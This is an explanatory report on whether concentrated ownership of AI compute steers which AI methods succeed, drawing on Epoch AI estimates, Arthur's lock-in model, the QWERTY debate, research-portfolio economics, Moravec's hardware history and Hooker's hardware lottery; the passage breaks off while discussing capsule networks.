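# Does concentrated computing power decide which kinds of AI get built, and could volunteer computing have changed the course?

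## The question and who holds the computing power

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems like those behind ChatGPT use very large amounts of computing power, which people in the field call compute. Developers need it to train systems, test design ideas, and run the finished products for users. A few companies own most of the machines that supply it. Some critics claim that this concentration, together with the money behind it, steers AI research toward some methods and away from others. A separate claim is that volunteers could have changed the course of AI by lending their home computers, as millions did for SETI@home, a search for radio signals from other civilizations.

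Concentrated computing power could steer AI research in several ways. It might change who does the research, as when a scientist leaves a university for a company because the company has the chips. It might change what people study, so that a doctoral student who would have worked on small, inspectable programs adapts a large language model instead. Or it might change which method wins in the end. Any of these effects can occur without the others. Companies could hire every specialist in the field without changing which method wins, if that method would have beaten its rivals anyway. Topics could shift for a decade and then shift back. So a count of papers can show that topics changed without showing which method would have won if computing power had been less concentrated.

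The claim that volunteer computing could have changed the course of AI has two versions, "sooner" and "different". In the "sooner" version, the same neural networks would have arrived earlier because volunteers would have supplied computing power that researchers could not afford. This requires only that volunteers supply enough of it. In the "different" version, another kind of system would have matured and remained in use. This also requires path dependence, meaning that early events, including accidental ones, affect which outcome a process reaches later, and some reason why home computers would have favoured other methods. Both versions are counterfactuals, claims about what would have happened under different past conditions, so nobody can observe the answer directly.

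### What training involves

A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic containing adjustable numbers, its parameters. In a language model, text goes in at one end, and a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) comes out at the other. At the start the parameters are random and the probabilities are useless. Training improves them in small steps. At each step the computer

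1. runs a batch of text through the network;
2. compares the probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and boils the mismatch down to a single number, the loss;
3. works backward through the network to find how the loss would change if each parameter rose slightly (the full list of these slopes is the gradient);
4. moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

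In symbols, the update is θ_new = θ_old − η × g, where θ is the parameters, g is the gradient and η is a step size that the researcher sets. A large training run repeats this update tens of thousands of times or more.

Nearly all the work of training a language model is multiplication and addition. A single arithmetic step is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. For each token, training takes about 2 FLOP per parameter in the forward pass and about 4 in the backward pass, so as a rule of thumb, total FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens. GPT-3, which OpenAI published in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens, which works out to about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022, can do about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak and perhaps 40% of that in practice. One H100 would take about 25 years to train GPT-3, and a thousand working together would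 take nine days.

Compute also gets cheaper. Nvidia's H100 chip cost six times as much as the company's 2016 flagship but performs seventeen times as much computation per dollar, according to *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Meanwhile, developers have raised their spending. *Computational Power and AI* (Vipra and Myers West, 2023), a primer from the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, reports that the compute in AI models doubled about every 21.3 months before deep learning (the use of neural networks with many layers) took hold around 2010, and about every 5.7 months afterward.

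Those doubling times allow a rough estimate of how much sooner progress could have come with volunteer computing. If volunteers had quadrupled researchers' compute, which is two doublings, they would have brought progress forward by about three and a half years before 2010 and a little less than one year afterwards. These estimates are generous because they assume that progress depended on compute alone, when it also required ideas and data.

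### Why training is hard to share out

Volunteer computing means running a project on computers that members of the public lend over the internet. SETI@home could use home computers because its work could be split into independent pieces. Each volunteer's machine downloaded a short stretch of radio recording, searched it, and sent back a small result. If a machine never replied, the organizers could send the same stretch to another. Some AI work can be split up in the same way. A researcher can try hundreds of settings for a small network on hundreds of separate machines, or have many copies of a program play practice games, with hardly any data passing between machines.

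Training one large network is harder to divide among machines, because every step starts from the parameters that the previous step produced. The usual method is data parallelism, in which each machine holds the whole model, works on different data and periodically shares its updates. In the simplest version, each machine shares an update as large as the model after every step. For GPT-3, at two bytes per parameter, that is 350 gigabytes. Links between neighbouring chips in a data centre carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, but a home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would need almost eight hours to send one update. A run of GPT-3's length has roughly 94,000 steps, so the uploads alone would take more than eighty years.

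No ordinary home computer could hold a model of that size. Pipeline parallelism avoids this limit by having each machine hold only some of the model's layers and pass its intermediate results to the next machine. But each machine then has to wait for the one before it, and a single volunteer who closes a laptop can stall the whole chain.

The eighty-year figure assumes the simplest method. Researchers have since found ways to share updates less often and to compress them. These make decentralized training at least conceivable, meaning that one model could be trained on machines in many places, with different owners and ordinary internet links. The slow links are also the best reason to take the "different" version of the volunteer claim seriously, because a method that needs little communication has an advantage on a network of home computers that it lacks inside a data centre.

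### Who owns the chips

Analysts add up chips of different makes by converting them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by the H100's, then multiplies by the number of chips. A million of Google's TPUv7 chips, each about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as about 2.3 million H100s. The unit measures peak arithmetic and leaves out memory and the links between chips, which can matter a good deal. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of the group's findings, estimates that in one year raw compute grew 2.6-fold and capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold.

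Epoch AI estimates that, by this measure, the five largest data-centre owners, or hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle), owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone held about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Most of that computing power comes from chips Google designs for itself. Chinese companies together held just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips, which Epoch AI puts at about 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million).

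Nobody publishes a register of chip owners, so these figures are estimates. For Nvidia's chips, Epoch AI starts with the company's statements about how much of its data-centre revenue comes from its biggest customers, uses analysts' estimates to divide that revenue among the hyperscalers, and checks the result against what each company spends. Epoch AI's newsletter gave a rounder and lower headline figure of about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The rise is better supported than the exact level.

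The total covers AI chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon. It excludes the processors and graphics cards in people's homes, which volunteers might have lent, so the 71% is a share of specialized machines only.

Epoch's ownership series stops at the end of 2025 because its numbers for early 2026 were not final when it made the calculation. Later evidence is mixed on whether ownership has become more concentrated. *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (Understanding AI, 2026) puts the same five companies' capital expenditure at $230 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, though some of that money goes on things like warehouses. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom, which makes Google's chips with it, shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of them in that quarter, double the quarter before. But Broadcom had planned to sell some of these chips directly to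 outside customers such as Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Nvidia also reported that customers outside the top five led its growth in the quarter to January 2026.

The five hyperscalers' share of the world's AI compute looks unlikely to fall below half by the end of 2026. If the total stock triples this year, as it did in 2025, other buyers would have to take about 60% of the new chips to bring the share below half. Nvidia's top five customers still accounted for slightly over half of its data-centre revenue at last report, and Google and Amazon also have their own chips.

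Chip design and manufacturing are even more concentrated. Epoch estimates that Nvidia supplied 62.5% of the AI compute shipped by the major chip designers between April and June 2026, and Google 25.4%, as reported in the Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google*. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes nearly all leading-edge AI chips. This may affect which AI methods get developed as much as control of the data centres does, because a researcher can switch cloud companies and still get a chip built for the same kind of arithmetic.

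### Who uses them

OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the compute they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and the smaller cloud company CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, together used probably fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million in operation. The 16 million figure is uncertain because it is based on the roughly 20 million that chipmakers had sold by then and assumes that each chip goes into operation one quarter after its sale. If the delay is two quarters, only about 12 million were running.

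Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (September 2026) gives separate estimates for five developers. It lists xAI, by then part of SpaceX, as SpaceXAI.

| Developer | Compute in use, December 2025 (million H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Whose chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Almost all rented |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's |
| Anthropic | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | Almost all rented |
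| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Mostly Meta's |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 | 0.55–0.70 | Mostly its own |

The five medians add up to about 6.1 million, which is 38% of the compute in operation if the total is 16 million and about half if it is 12 million. OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI account for about 3.5 million of the 6.1 million.

Much of the rest serves cloud customers and recommendation systems, the programs that choose which posts, videos and advertisements a person sees. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business, whose customers include companies that pay to use Google's own Gemini models. Outside analysts thought Meta split its compute about evenly between recommendation and frontier AI in mid-2025, before it shifted more toward frontier AI.

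Some of this remainder may go to other kinds of AI, but it can also go to the method the leading developers prefer. Epoch AI notes that many recommendation systems now run on large transformers. Language models use the same network design.

Developers don't use all their compute for research either. In 2025, OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and training and about half to serve users. Epoch AI found that in 2024, most of OpenAI's research and training compute went to experiments, with less going to final training runs. If concentration influences the choice of methods inside companies, it probably does so through these experiments, because researchers use them to decide which methods to train at full scale.

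The gap between owners and users of computing power may also narrow. In a deliberately naive projection, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple their compute every year while the world total triples. Their share would then double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five.

### The argument over steering

Vipra and Myers West argue on economic grounds that access to compute influences "what kind of AI gets built", which organizations can develop it and which ones profit from it. Chips are scarce, so a start-up needs credits or a contract from a large technology company before it can train a large model. A company that has already paid for data centres has a reason to promote large models, because it earns its money back when customers keep wanting them. Universities have fallen behind, and the largest academic model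 of recent years had used only 1% of the compute of the largest industrial one. They also draw on Sara Hooker's idea of the hardware lottery, in which a research idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software.

Meredith Whittaker, a co-founder of AI Now, had made a similar argument in her 2021 essay "The Steep Cost of Capture". She argued that the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition, which set off the deep learning boom, came mainly from more data and compute, since the core techniques were about two decades old. The companies that held both were therefore well placed to define what counted as progress, and academics came to depend on them for access and funding.

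The best-known case for the other side is "The Bitter Lesson", a short 2019 essay by the computer scientist Richard Sutton, which predates both texts and does not mention market power. Sutton describes a pattern that recurred over seventy years of AI research. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which helps for a while, but then progress stalls. Eventually a more general method, based on search or learning, overtakes it because it improves as compute gets cheaper. His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. On this view, large-scale methods won because they work, and people who preferred something more elegant were slow to accept that.

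The two sides agree on more than their tone suggests. Vipra and Myers West also say that models keep growing because larger models now tend to be more capable. Their work on scarcity and contracts provides good evidence about who can take part, and it establishes that data centre owners have a motive to favour large models, but not that another method would have done as well with the same support. The rental market also weakens their case a little, because cloud companies will in principle rent chips to researchers using any method. But researchers have to pay, and hourly prices for these chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely cause.

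In his essay, Sutton takes the steady fall in the price of compute as given and asks which methods benefit, but he doesn't consider what kind of compute became cheap, or for whom. A method could be the best choice for tightly linked chips in a data centre and still be the wrong choice for a million home computers on slow connections. Most of his examples also come from contests in which the losing side had no way left to use more compute, so they provide little evidence about rival methods that could have scaled but never got the chips.

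## Economic theory of how a technology becomes locked in

Lock-in occurs when a single adopter can no longer gain by switching to a rival technology, even if the rival would serve everyone better. An AI method that could have scaled but never got the chips would be an example. Economists have shown how a market can become locked in without anyone choosing badly, but they disagree about how often this happens.

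A product often becomes less competitive as more people adopt it. Norway has a limited number of good sites for hydroelectric dams, so hydropower gets more expensive as it spreads, and oil keeps part of the market. In *Increasing Returns*, a short account of his research, W. Brian Arthur contrasts this with products that gain an advantage as more people adopt them, a pattern economists call increasing returns. When two such products compete, an early lead tends to grow, and the leader may owe it partly to luck.

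### Arthur's model

Arthur's best-known paper on lock-in, *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989), presents a simple model in which two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an obsolete one. People choose one at a time, each when their old machine wears out, and they can't wait or switch later. Half of them lean toward A and half toward B, and they arrive in random order. Each person's payoff is a fixed amount that reflects their own needs, plus a small amount for each earlier adopter of the same technology.

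Take natural preferences of 10 against 8 and a gain of 0.1 for each earlier adopter. If n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen A and B, the payoffs are:

| | Payoff from A | Payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| A-leaning person | 10 + 0.1 × n_A | 8 + 0.1 × n_B |
| B-leaning person | 8 + 0.1 × n_A | 10 + 0.1 × n_B |

At first people follow their own taste. When A and B have equal numbers of adopters, an A-leaning person gets 2 points more from A, and this advantage shrinks by 0.1 for each adopter B is ahead. Once B leads by more than 20, the A-leaning person is better off with B. So is everyone who comes later, because each new adopter of B lengthens the lead. The same happens in reverse if A gets more than 20 ahead. In general, the threshold is the gap in preference divided by the gain per adopter, here 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20.

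Until then the lead moves up or down by one with each arrival, as if decided by a fair coin toss. *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*, an online restatement, links this to the "gambler's ruin" problem, in which a gambler bets one coin per toss until he has won or lost a set amount. He always reaches one of these limits eventually. In the example, reaching a limit takes 441 adopters on average (21 squared, assuming that anyone exactly indifferent follows their own taste). The chance that A wins is (21 + A's lead) ÷ 42, so it starts at one half and rises to 74% if A happens to get ten ahead.

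The winner may also be the worse technology. Suppose A-leaning people get only 7 from B before counting other users. If everyone used the same technology, the average person would now get half a point more from A than from B. B has to lead by more than 30 to win over the A-leaning people, while A still needs only 20 to win over the B-leaning people. This raises A's chance of taking the whole market, but only to 60%, and B takes it in the other 40% of cases.

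In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, an earlier version of the paper, Arthur (1983) compares this with markets where popularity doesn't raise a technology's payoff. If payoffs stay constant, people keep following their own taste and each technology ends up with half the market. If payoffs fall as more people adopt a technology, people move away from the crowded one and the market also splits evenly. In both cases, the order in which people arrive matters less as the market grows. Under increasing returns, that order decides the outcome, and even an observer who knows everyone's preferences can't predict it.

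Lock-in is hard to undo with ordinary subsidies. In the original example, if a government offered a subsidy worth 3 points to each person who chose B before anyone had chosen, B would take the whole market. Once A led by 100, even a B-leaning person would be 8 points better off with A, so the same subsidy would not change anyone's choice. Arthur describes policy here as a razor's edge, because small subsidies fail and large ones drive out the technology that was ahead.

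Lock-in requires the gains from adoption to keep growing. If only the first 15 adopters of each technology improve it, popularity can add at most 1.5 points, which is less than the 2-point difference in taste, so A and B share the market indefinitely. Arthur makes the same point about learning that eventually runs out. He also assumes that nobody can wait, that later adopters bring no benefit to earlier ones, and that no company owns A or B and can set its price. According to the 1989 paper's summary, rational expectations about what others will choose can make lock-in more likely.

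### One large buyer or many small ones

In Arthur's model, each buyer takes one unit. If a company instead bought 30 units of its preferred technology at the start, that single purchase would push the technology past the threshold and lock it in. Many small, uncoordinated buyers arriving at random also produce lock-in, after 441 purchases on average. Dispersed ownership therefore does not prevent lock-in if the returns are strong enough.

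Dispersion does delay lock-in. It takes about 441 units on average when buyers take one unit each, but about 125 when they buy in blocks of five. Until then, people keep adopting and improving both technologies. Small buyers also choose the better technology slightly more often. In the example where A is better, they choose it 60% of the time, whereas a single large buyer who is equally likely to lean either way chooses it half the time. But a large buyer who has to serve both kinds of user would compare the averages and pick A every time.

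This weakens the claim that concentration steers AI, at least in its simplest form. The five hyperscalers would act as one large buyer only if they all backed the same method. If five hundred owners held those chips instead, they could still settle on one method, because each would want the tools and staff that came with it. They would probably take longer, and the delay could matter a good deal if a rival method needed only a few more years of work.

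### Sources of increasing returns in AI

The transformer, the design that language models share, is the obvious candidate for lock-in. Most of its computation consists of multiplying large grids of numbers, which graphics chips do very well. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) describes a feedback loop in which a model that trains efficiently on the available chips attracts benchmarks, better tools and investment, and so comes to look inevitable. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) applies Arthur's theory directly, describing how hardware, model size, demand and software reinforce one another. Both papers draw on Hooker's hardware lottery, though *The Giant Hippocampus* acknowledges that a good fit with the hardware doesn't show that the alternatives were better.

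In Arthur's terms, an additional adopter could raise the payoff for the next one in at least five ways:

- Chip designers speed up the arithmetic that most of their customers run, so a popular method gets faster hardware with each generation.
- Software libraries improve as more people use and repair them. A researcher with an unusual method has to write and tune much of the code alone.
- Students learn the methods that employers use, and employers pick methods that applicants already know.
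- Benchmarks, the shared tests on which researchers compare systems, tend to measure what the popular method can do. If a system does something else well, its developers may have no score to show for it.
- Investors put money into methods that they expect others to fund too. This can be true for a time simply because enough of them believe it.

The more these gains spill over to a method's rivals, the less they favour that method. Suppose that in the example each adopter of A also improves B by half as much. Then one technology has to lead by more than 40 adopters before it locks in, and the average wait for lock-in rises from 441 adopters to about 1,700. Graphics chips speed up almost any neural network, so they may do little to lock in the transformer against another network built from the same multiplications. They would do much more to lock in neural networks against programs that reason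 with explicit rules, because those programs need a different kind of arithmetic.

Some forces work against lock-in. When demand for a method makes its chips scarce, as in early 2026, the higher price makes methods that run well on ordinary processors relatively more attractive. The shortage of good dam sites in Norway works the same way. Expectations can also collapse. *Toward a new AI winter?* (2026) presents a model in which uninterrupted growth makes a market's potential look boundless, which leads to overinvestment and then a bust. If investors all pulled out at once, they could end a lock-in that their enthusiasm had helped create, though they might also cut funding for rival methods.

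*The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) finds increasing returns in combining data with compute, but notes that leadership among the big models is unusually unstable, since a company that stops innovating quickly loses its position. This turnover is weak evidence about whether a technology is locked in, because one company can overtake another while both train transformers.

### The keyboard dispute

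The standard example of lock-in is the typewriter keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) begins with Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer whose machine jammed when a typist struck certain keys in quick succession. Sholes spent years rearranging an alphabetical keyboard to reduce the jams. In 1873 the arms maker Remington took over production, and its mechanics moved the R to the top row, which let salesmen type TYPE WRITER using only that row. At the start of the 1880s there were only about 5,000 of these machines in the United States.

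By then other inventors had built typewriters that avoided the jamming problem. Some had a more sensible layout, with a home row of ten letters that can spell over 70% of English words. But touch typing, which arrived late in the 1880s, developed on Remington's keyboard. Employers wanted machines their typists could use, and typists wanted to learn the layout they would find in offices. Manufacturers could change their keys cheaply, while typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival machines began to offer QWERTY as well.

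David's argument depends on QWERTY being worse than some available alternative. He cites US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which the Dvorak layout, patented in 1932, repaid the cost of retraining typists within ten days. According to a text reposted on Yarchive, an archive of internet posts, August Dvorak himself oversaw the Navy study. *The Fable of the Keys* (Liebowitz and Margolis, 1990) reviews the typing experiments and ergonomic studies and reports virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Galbraith and Kay, 2025) also disputes the layout's accidental origin, attributing it to deliberate design and a patent strategy. David still gives a good account of how a standard takes hold, but the keyboard is poor evidence that markets choose badly.

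Liebowitz and Margolis's *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* turned the dispute into a general test with three degrees of path dependence, which the transformer can illustrate.

1. First degree: an early choice lasts, but does no harm. Another design would have worked about as well, and chance decided between them.
2. Second degree: the choice turns out to be worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time.
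3. Third degree: somebody knew or could have found out that the alternative was better, and a feasible arrangement would have secured it at a cost below the benefit, yet nobody made that arrangement.

They accept that the first two degrees are common, but they think only the third shows that a market has failed, and they know of no convincing case of it. If switching everyone to a better keyboard would cost more than the benefit, keeping the old one is not a mistake.

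Liebowitz and Margolis also ask why nobody would profit from correcting an avoidable loss. In another of Arthur's examples, technology A gives the first adopter a payoff of 10 and technology B a payoff of only 4. Everyone picks A, even though B improves faster and would be the better choice with more than thirty adopters. Liebowitz and Margolis reply that an owner of B could pay early adopters to join and recover the money from later ones. They give the example of home video. Sony's Betamax had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, but VHS offered longer recordings and had the backing of a group of manufacturers. By mid-1979, VHS was outselling Betamax by more than two to one.

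This reply is weaker for AI than for video recorders. VHS had owners who stood to gain from its success, whereas AI researchers usually publish their methods. If a company spends a billion dollars developing a neglected method, competitors may copy it within months. A start-up that designs its own chip for an unusual method is closer to the VHS case, but it needs investors who will fund it through the years when its product is worse than established ones.

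A footnote by Liebowitz and Margolis contains a harder objection to the "different" version of the volunteer claim. Electric cars might now be better than petrol cars if engineers had worked on batteries for the whole twentieth century. Liebowitz and Margolis call this idea hypothetical path dependence and point out that nobody can prove or refute it, because nobody knows what that research would have found. The same objection applies to Arthur's suggestion that steam cars might have been preferable with enough development. AI researchers have a slightly better chance of an answer, since they can train a neglected method today on the same budget as a transformer. That would show how good the method is now, but not how good it would have become with twenty years of steady funding.

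### Models of research direction

Arthur's buyers choose between existing technologies, while research funders decide which technologies to develop. Daron Acemoglu's *Diversity and Technological Progress* (2011) gives a reason why funders may neglect alternatives even when everyone expects to need them. Suppose one line of research sells today, and an alternative will become valuable at some unknown later date. An inventor who improves the alternative now earns nothing until that date, and by then someone else may have brought out a better version. If each year there is a one-in-ten chance that demand changes and a three-in-ten chance that a better version appears, the inventor has only about a one-in-four chance of still holding the best version when demand changes. Society benefits either way because later inventors build on the earlier work, but the inventor may not, so private funders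 invest too little in the alternative.

Acemoglu's partial remedy is to have researchers with different interests and beliefs, some of whom will pursue unprofitable lines of research anyway. Universities suit such researchers. Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008), in *Academic freedom, private-sector focus, and the process of innovation*, argue that universities matter for early-stage research because they commit in advance to letting scientists choose their own projects, while companies can direct their work toward a particular goal. If AI specialists move from universities to companies, research could become less varied even if total spending on it rises.

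However, academics' research may not be very varied to begin with. *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios* (Dasgupta and Maskin, 1987) models two competing research teams that can choose similar or different projects. Society benefits only from the best result, whichever team finds it, but the winning team takes the whole reward. The teams therefore choose projects that are more similar than would be best for society.

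A made-up example shows why. A prize is worth 100, and the obvious project has a 40% chance of winning it. If two labs pursue that project in the same way, they succeed or fail together and split the prize, so each can expect 20. If one lab switched to an unusual project with an independent 20% chance, it would win the full prize 12% of the time and half of it 8% of the time. It could then expect only 16, so it stays with the obvious project. Switching would have raised the chance that at least one lab succeeds from 40% to 52%, but the gain would have gone to the other lab, which would no longer have to split the prize every time it succeeded.

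An owner of both labs would count that gain and choose the more varied pair of projects. On this reasoning, concentration could broaden research, contrary to what critics of the large AI companies expect. The assumption about rewards is plausible for AI, since *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* also makes a model's value depend on its lead over competitors.

Dasgupta and Maskin call their conclusion tentative, and it depends on the unusual project being more expensive or less likely to work. If the unusual project had the same 40% chance of working as the obvious one, the second lab would expect 32 from it and would switch without encouragement. Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, likewise find that neither firms nor society prefer similar projects as such. Dasgupta and Maskin also find that the same race can push firms into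 projects that are too risky, so competition does not simply make research cautious. They end by remarking that academics "work on projects which are far too similar".

A single owner can also choose to run fewer projects than competing labs would. If the unusual project has a 30% chance of success and each lab costs 19 to run, a competing lab would take it on because it expects to earn 24, partly at the other lab's expense. An owner of both labs would gain only 18 from the second project and would close it. Letina, in *The road not taken*, finds this kind of result in a fuller model, where a merger reduces both the variety of projects and the amount of duplicated work. In *Mergers and Innovation Portfolios*, Moraga-González, Motchenkova and Nevrekar show that a merger can instead move money from the most profitable project to the alternative. Consumers gain from that shift only when firms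 capture a larger share of the social benefit from the more profitable project than from the alternative.

### What the theory cannot show without data

Economic theory therefore gives no general answer on whether fewer owners of compute means fewer kinds of AI. That depends on what the projects cost, how likely they are to work, and how much of the benefit their owners can keep. Nobody has good estimates of any of these for most neglected AI methods.

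The transformer's dominance does not by itself show that the field is locked into an inferior method. In Arthur's model, A's market share goes to 100% if every adopter prefers A, but also if tastes are evenly divided and A gets an early lead by luck. Sutton's explanation, that large-scale methods won because they work, resembles the first case, while Vipra and Myers West's resembles the second. We cannot distinguish the two explanations from market shares alone.

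Researchers could separate these explanations by studying cases where funding or hardware changed for reasons unrelated to a method's merits, and by comparing rival methods on equal budgets. They would also need to measure how much a method improves because other people use it, and whether that improvement is slowing down.

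## Historical cases of machines steering AI research

Several times in the history of AI, researchers' machines changed for reasons unrelated to the merits of any AI method. Those episodes give some idea of how much hardware influences research. Hans Moravec, then a doctoral student working on robot vision at Stanford, argued in *The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE* (1976) that AI was progressing slowly because its computers were about a million times too weak.

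### Thirty years at one speed

Moravec based the figure partly on eyesight. He estimated that human vision performs about 10,000 simple operations, such as finding every edge, on a million-pixel image each second. A PDP-10, a common computer in AI laboratories, needed 160 seconds for one such operation, so it was 1.6 million times too slow to match human vision. A separate estimate from the number of neurons in the brain also gave a factor of about a million. Researchers had even less power than this because they shared the machine and wrote in convenient but slow languages, so one person might get a thousandth of its computing power.

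Moravec compared the field to early aviation. A designer with a weak engine needs a nearly perfect wing to get off the ground, while a strong engine can lift even a poor wing, which the designer can then improve. He thought AI researchers with weak computers were looking for clever shortcuts that might not exist. He also thought colleagues avoided the subject of computing power because they feared losing funding if AI looked impractical. He accused influential researchers of snobbery because they hoped to find general laws of intelligence and disdained problems of scale.

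*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976) is a reply in a file marked with the initials of John McCarthy, the head of Stanford's AI laboratory. It accepts that the shortest path to AI may include a million times more computing power, but doubts that existing ideas would be enough even with a billion times more. By Moravec's own figures, a PDP-10 could fully process one image in about two days, and a newer machine could do it in nine hours. It argues that if speed were the only obstacle, Moravec could already have demonstrated the solution by running it slowly. This is a good objection, but it assumes that somebody knows which program to run. A researcher who has to find the right program by experiment would make little progress at two days per image.

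In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) included a history of the machines AI researchers had used, with their speeds in MIPS (millions of instructions per second). General computing power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a typical AI program hardly changed.

| Period | Typical machine | Price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | Comparable to a 1998 supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
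| 1960s | PDP-1, PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | Vax | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Mid-1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

Moravec mostly blames funding for AI researchers' lack of faster computers. In the 1950s a few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. Early results were disappointing, and after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the US government kept funding the work but paid for medium-sized machines. Military support fell at the end of the Vietnam War, so laboratories spent the 1970s using ageing PDP-10s. Funding recovered a little in the 1980s, but by then more research groups shared it. As computing became cheaper, the field equipped more people, and each person's machine stayed as slow as before.

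The computing power available to individual AI programs stayed flat partly because it was spread among many researchers. In comments published with Moravec's 1998 essay, the economist Robin Hanson asked whether AI would have advanced faster if a few researchers had received supercomputers and the rest had lost their jobs. Moravec replied with a small model in which the price of computing halves every year. A thousand researchers with ordinary workstations reach human-level AI in year 20. Ten researchers who spend the same budget on supercomputers could reach it in year 14, but only if they make all the discoveries the thousand would have made. Moravec doubted they could, because discoveries depend on luck and on the number of people trying.

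Pooling machines was also difficult. Moravec spent a 1992 sabbatical trying to adapt a robot-mapping program to a Connection Machine, a computer with 4,096 small processors. Data moved between the processors so slowly that the program never ran faster than about 40 MIPS, twice the speed of his desktop workstation. He had more success running learning programs on a few dozen workstations at a time over holiday periods, a form of volunteer computing within one building. He couldn't control a robot that way, because colleagues complained when their machines slowed down.

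After 1990 the computing power available to each AI program roughly doubled every year, to 30 MIPS in 1994 and 500 in 1998. Programs began to read text, recognize speech and drive cars across country. This timing supports Moravec, and so does the history of computer chess. Computer companies had lent chess programmers their best machines since the 1960s for the publicity, and chess programs kept improving while the rest of the field still worked with 1 MIPS. Chess is an unusual problem, though, with fixed rules and a clear winner. Hanson noted that many researchers avoided such problems because they believed their own programs needed knowledge more than speed.

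Moravec also noticed that faster machines changed which methods worked best. When common computers reached 10 MIPS, programs that read printed text relied on hand-designed detectors for parts of letters. Past 100 MIPS, programs appeared that learned unusual typefaces from examples. At 10 MIPS, a researcher who preferred learning methods would have had the worse product.

### The hardware lottery

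Moravec wrote mainly about the pace of AI, while Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020) is more concerned with which ideas succeed. For decades, Hooker argues, general-purpose processors improved so predictably that specialized chips were rarely worth the expense. A new chip took two or three years and $30–80 million to develop, and general-purpose processors could catch up soon afterward. Researchers therefore took the hardware as given. But even a good idea needs suitable chips and software, and if either is missing, it looks like a failure.

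Her main case is the neural network. Researchers invented backpropagation, which finds the gradient by working backward through a network, in 1963 and reinvented it in 1976 and 1988. By 1989 they had combined it with convolutional networks, which detect the same small patterns anywhere in an image. The field did not widely accept deep networks until roughly two decades later.

Hooker blames this largely on the CPU, the general-purpose processor in an ordinary computer. A network layer with a thousand inputs and a thousand outputs needs a million multiplications, none of which depends on another, so many simple processors could share the work. A CPU of that period handled instructions more or less one at a time and fetched data from memory through a single channel. Some laboratories built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but without a consumer market the laboratories could not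 afford to keep improving them.

Symbolic AI, which stores facts and applies if-then rules to them, had more suitable languages and hardware. Most mainstream researchers worked on it from the 1960s to the mid-1980s. Students of AI had to learn Lisp or Prolog, programming languages that suit logical rules but make neural networks awkward to write. Companies sold Lisp machines, workstations that ran the language quickly, and Japan's Fifth Generation project designed computers for logic programming. Hooker argues that this support helps explain why symbolic AI stayed popular for so long.

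But suitable hardware can prolong an approach without making it succeed, and symbolic AI stalled despite having such hardware. Włodzisław Duch, another commenter on Moravec's 1998 essay, recalled that the Fifth Generation project had stressed how many logical inferences per second its machines would make, but had produced little.

Hooker's most recent case is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that Sara Sabour, Nicholas Frosst and Geoffrey Hinton built in 2017. A capsule is a small group of numbers that represents an object or one of its parts, including its position and angle. A capsule for a part, such as a nose, passes its output to whichever capsule for a whole object, such as a face, best agrees with it. The aim was to recognize an object from an unfamiliar angle without learning every view separately.

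In *Machine learning systems are stuck in a rut*, Barham and Isard (2019) report that the operations in capsule networks ran reasonably well on CPUs but badly on graphics chips (GPUs) and Google's own AI chips (TPUs). Engineers write and tune code by hand for a small set of common operations on those chips, and capsules need different ones. Tools that generate code for new operations were unreliable. In one trial on a standard operation, an hour's search produced code eight times slower than it should have been. The best workaround was to build capsules out of the existing operations, which meant moving about a hundred times more data than necessary.

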